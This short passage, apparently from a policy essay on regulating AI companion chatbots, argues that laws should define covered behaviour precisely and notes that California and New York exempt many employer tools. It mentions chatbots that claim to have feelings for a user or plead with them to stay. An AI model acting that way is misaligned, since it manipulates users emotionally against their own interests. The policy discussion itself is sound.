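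These arguments are better reasons for precise definitions than for exempting whole products. A law could apply to any chatbot that claims to have feelings for a user or pleads with them to stay, whatever its maker calls it. A coding assistant that does neither would have to do almost nothing to comply. The same approach could protect Ana if the law also covered tools that employers use, but California and New York explicitly exempt many of those tools.
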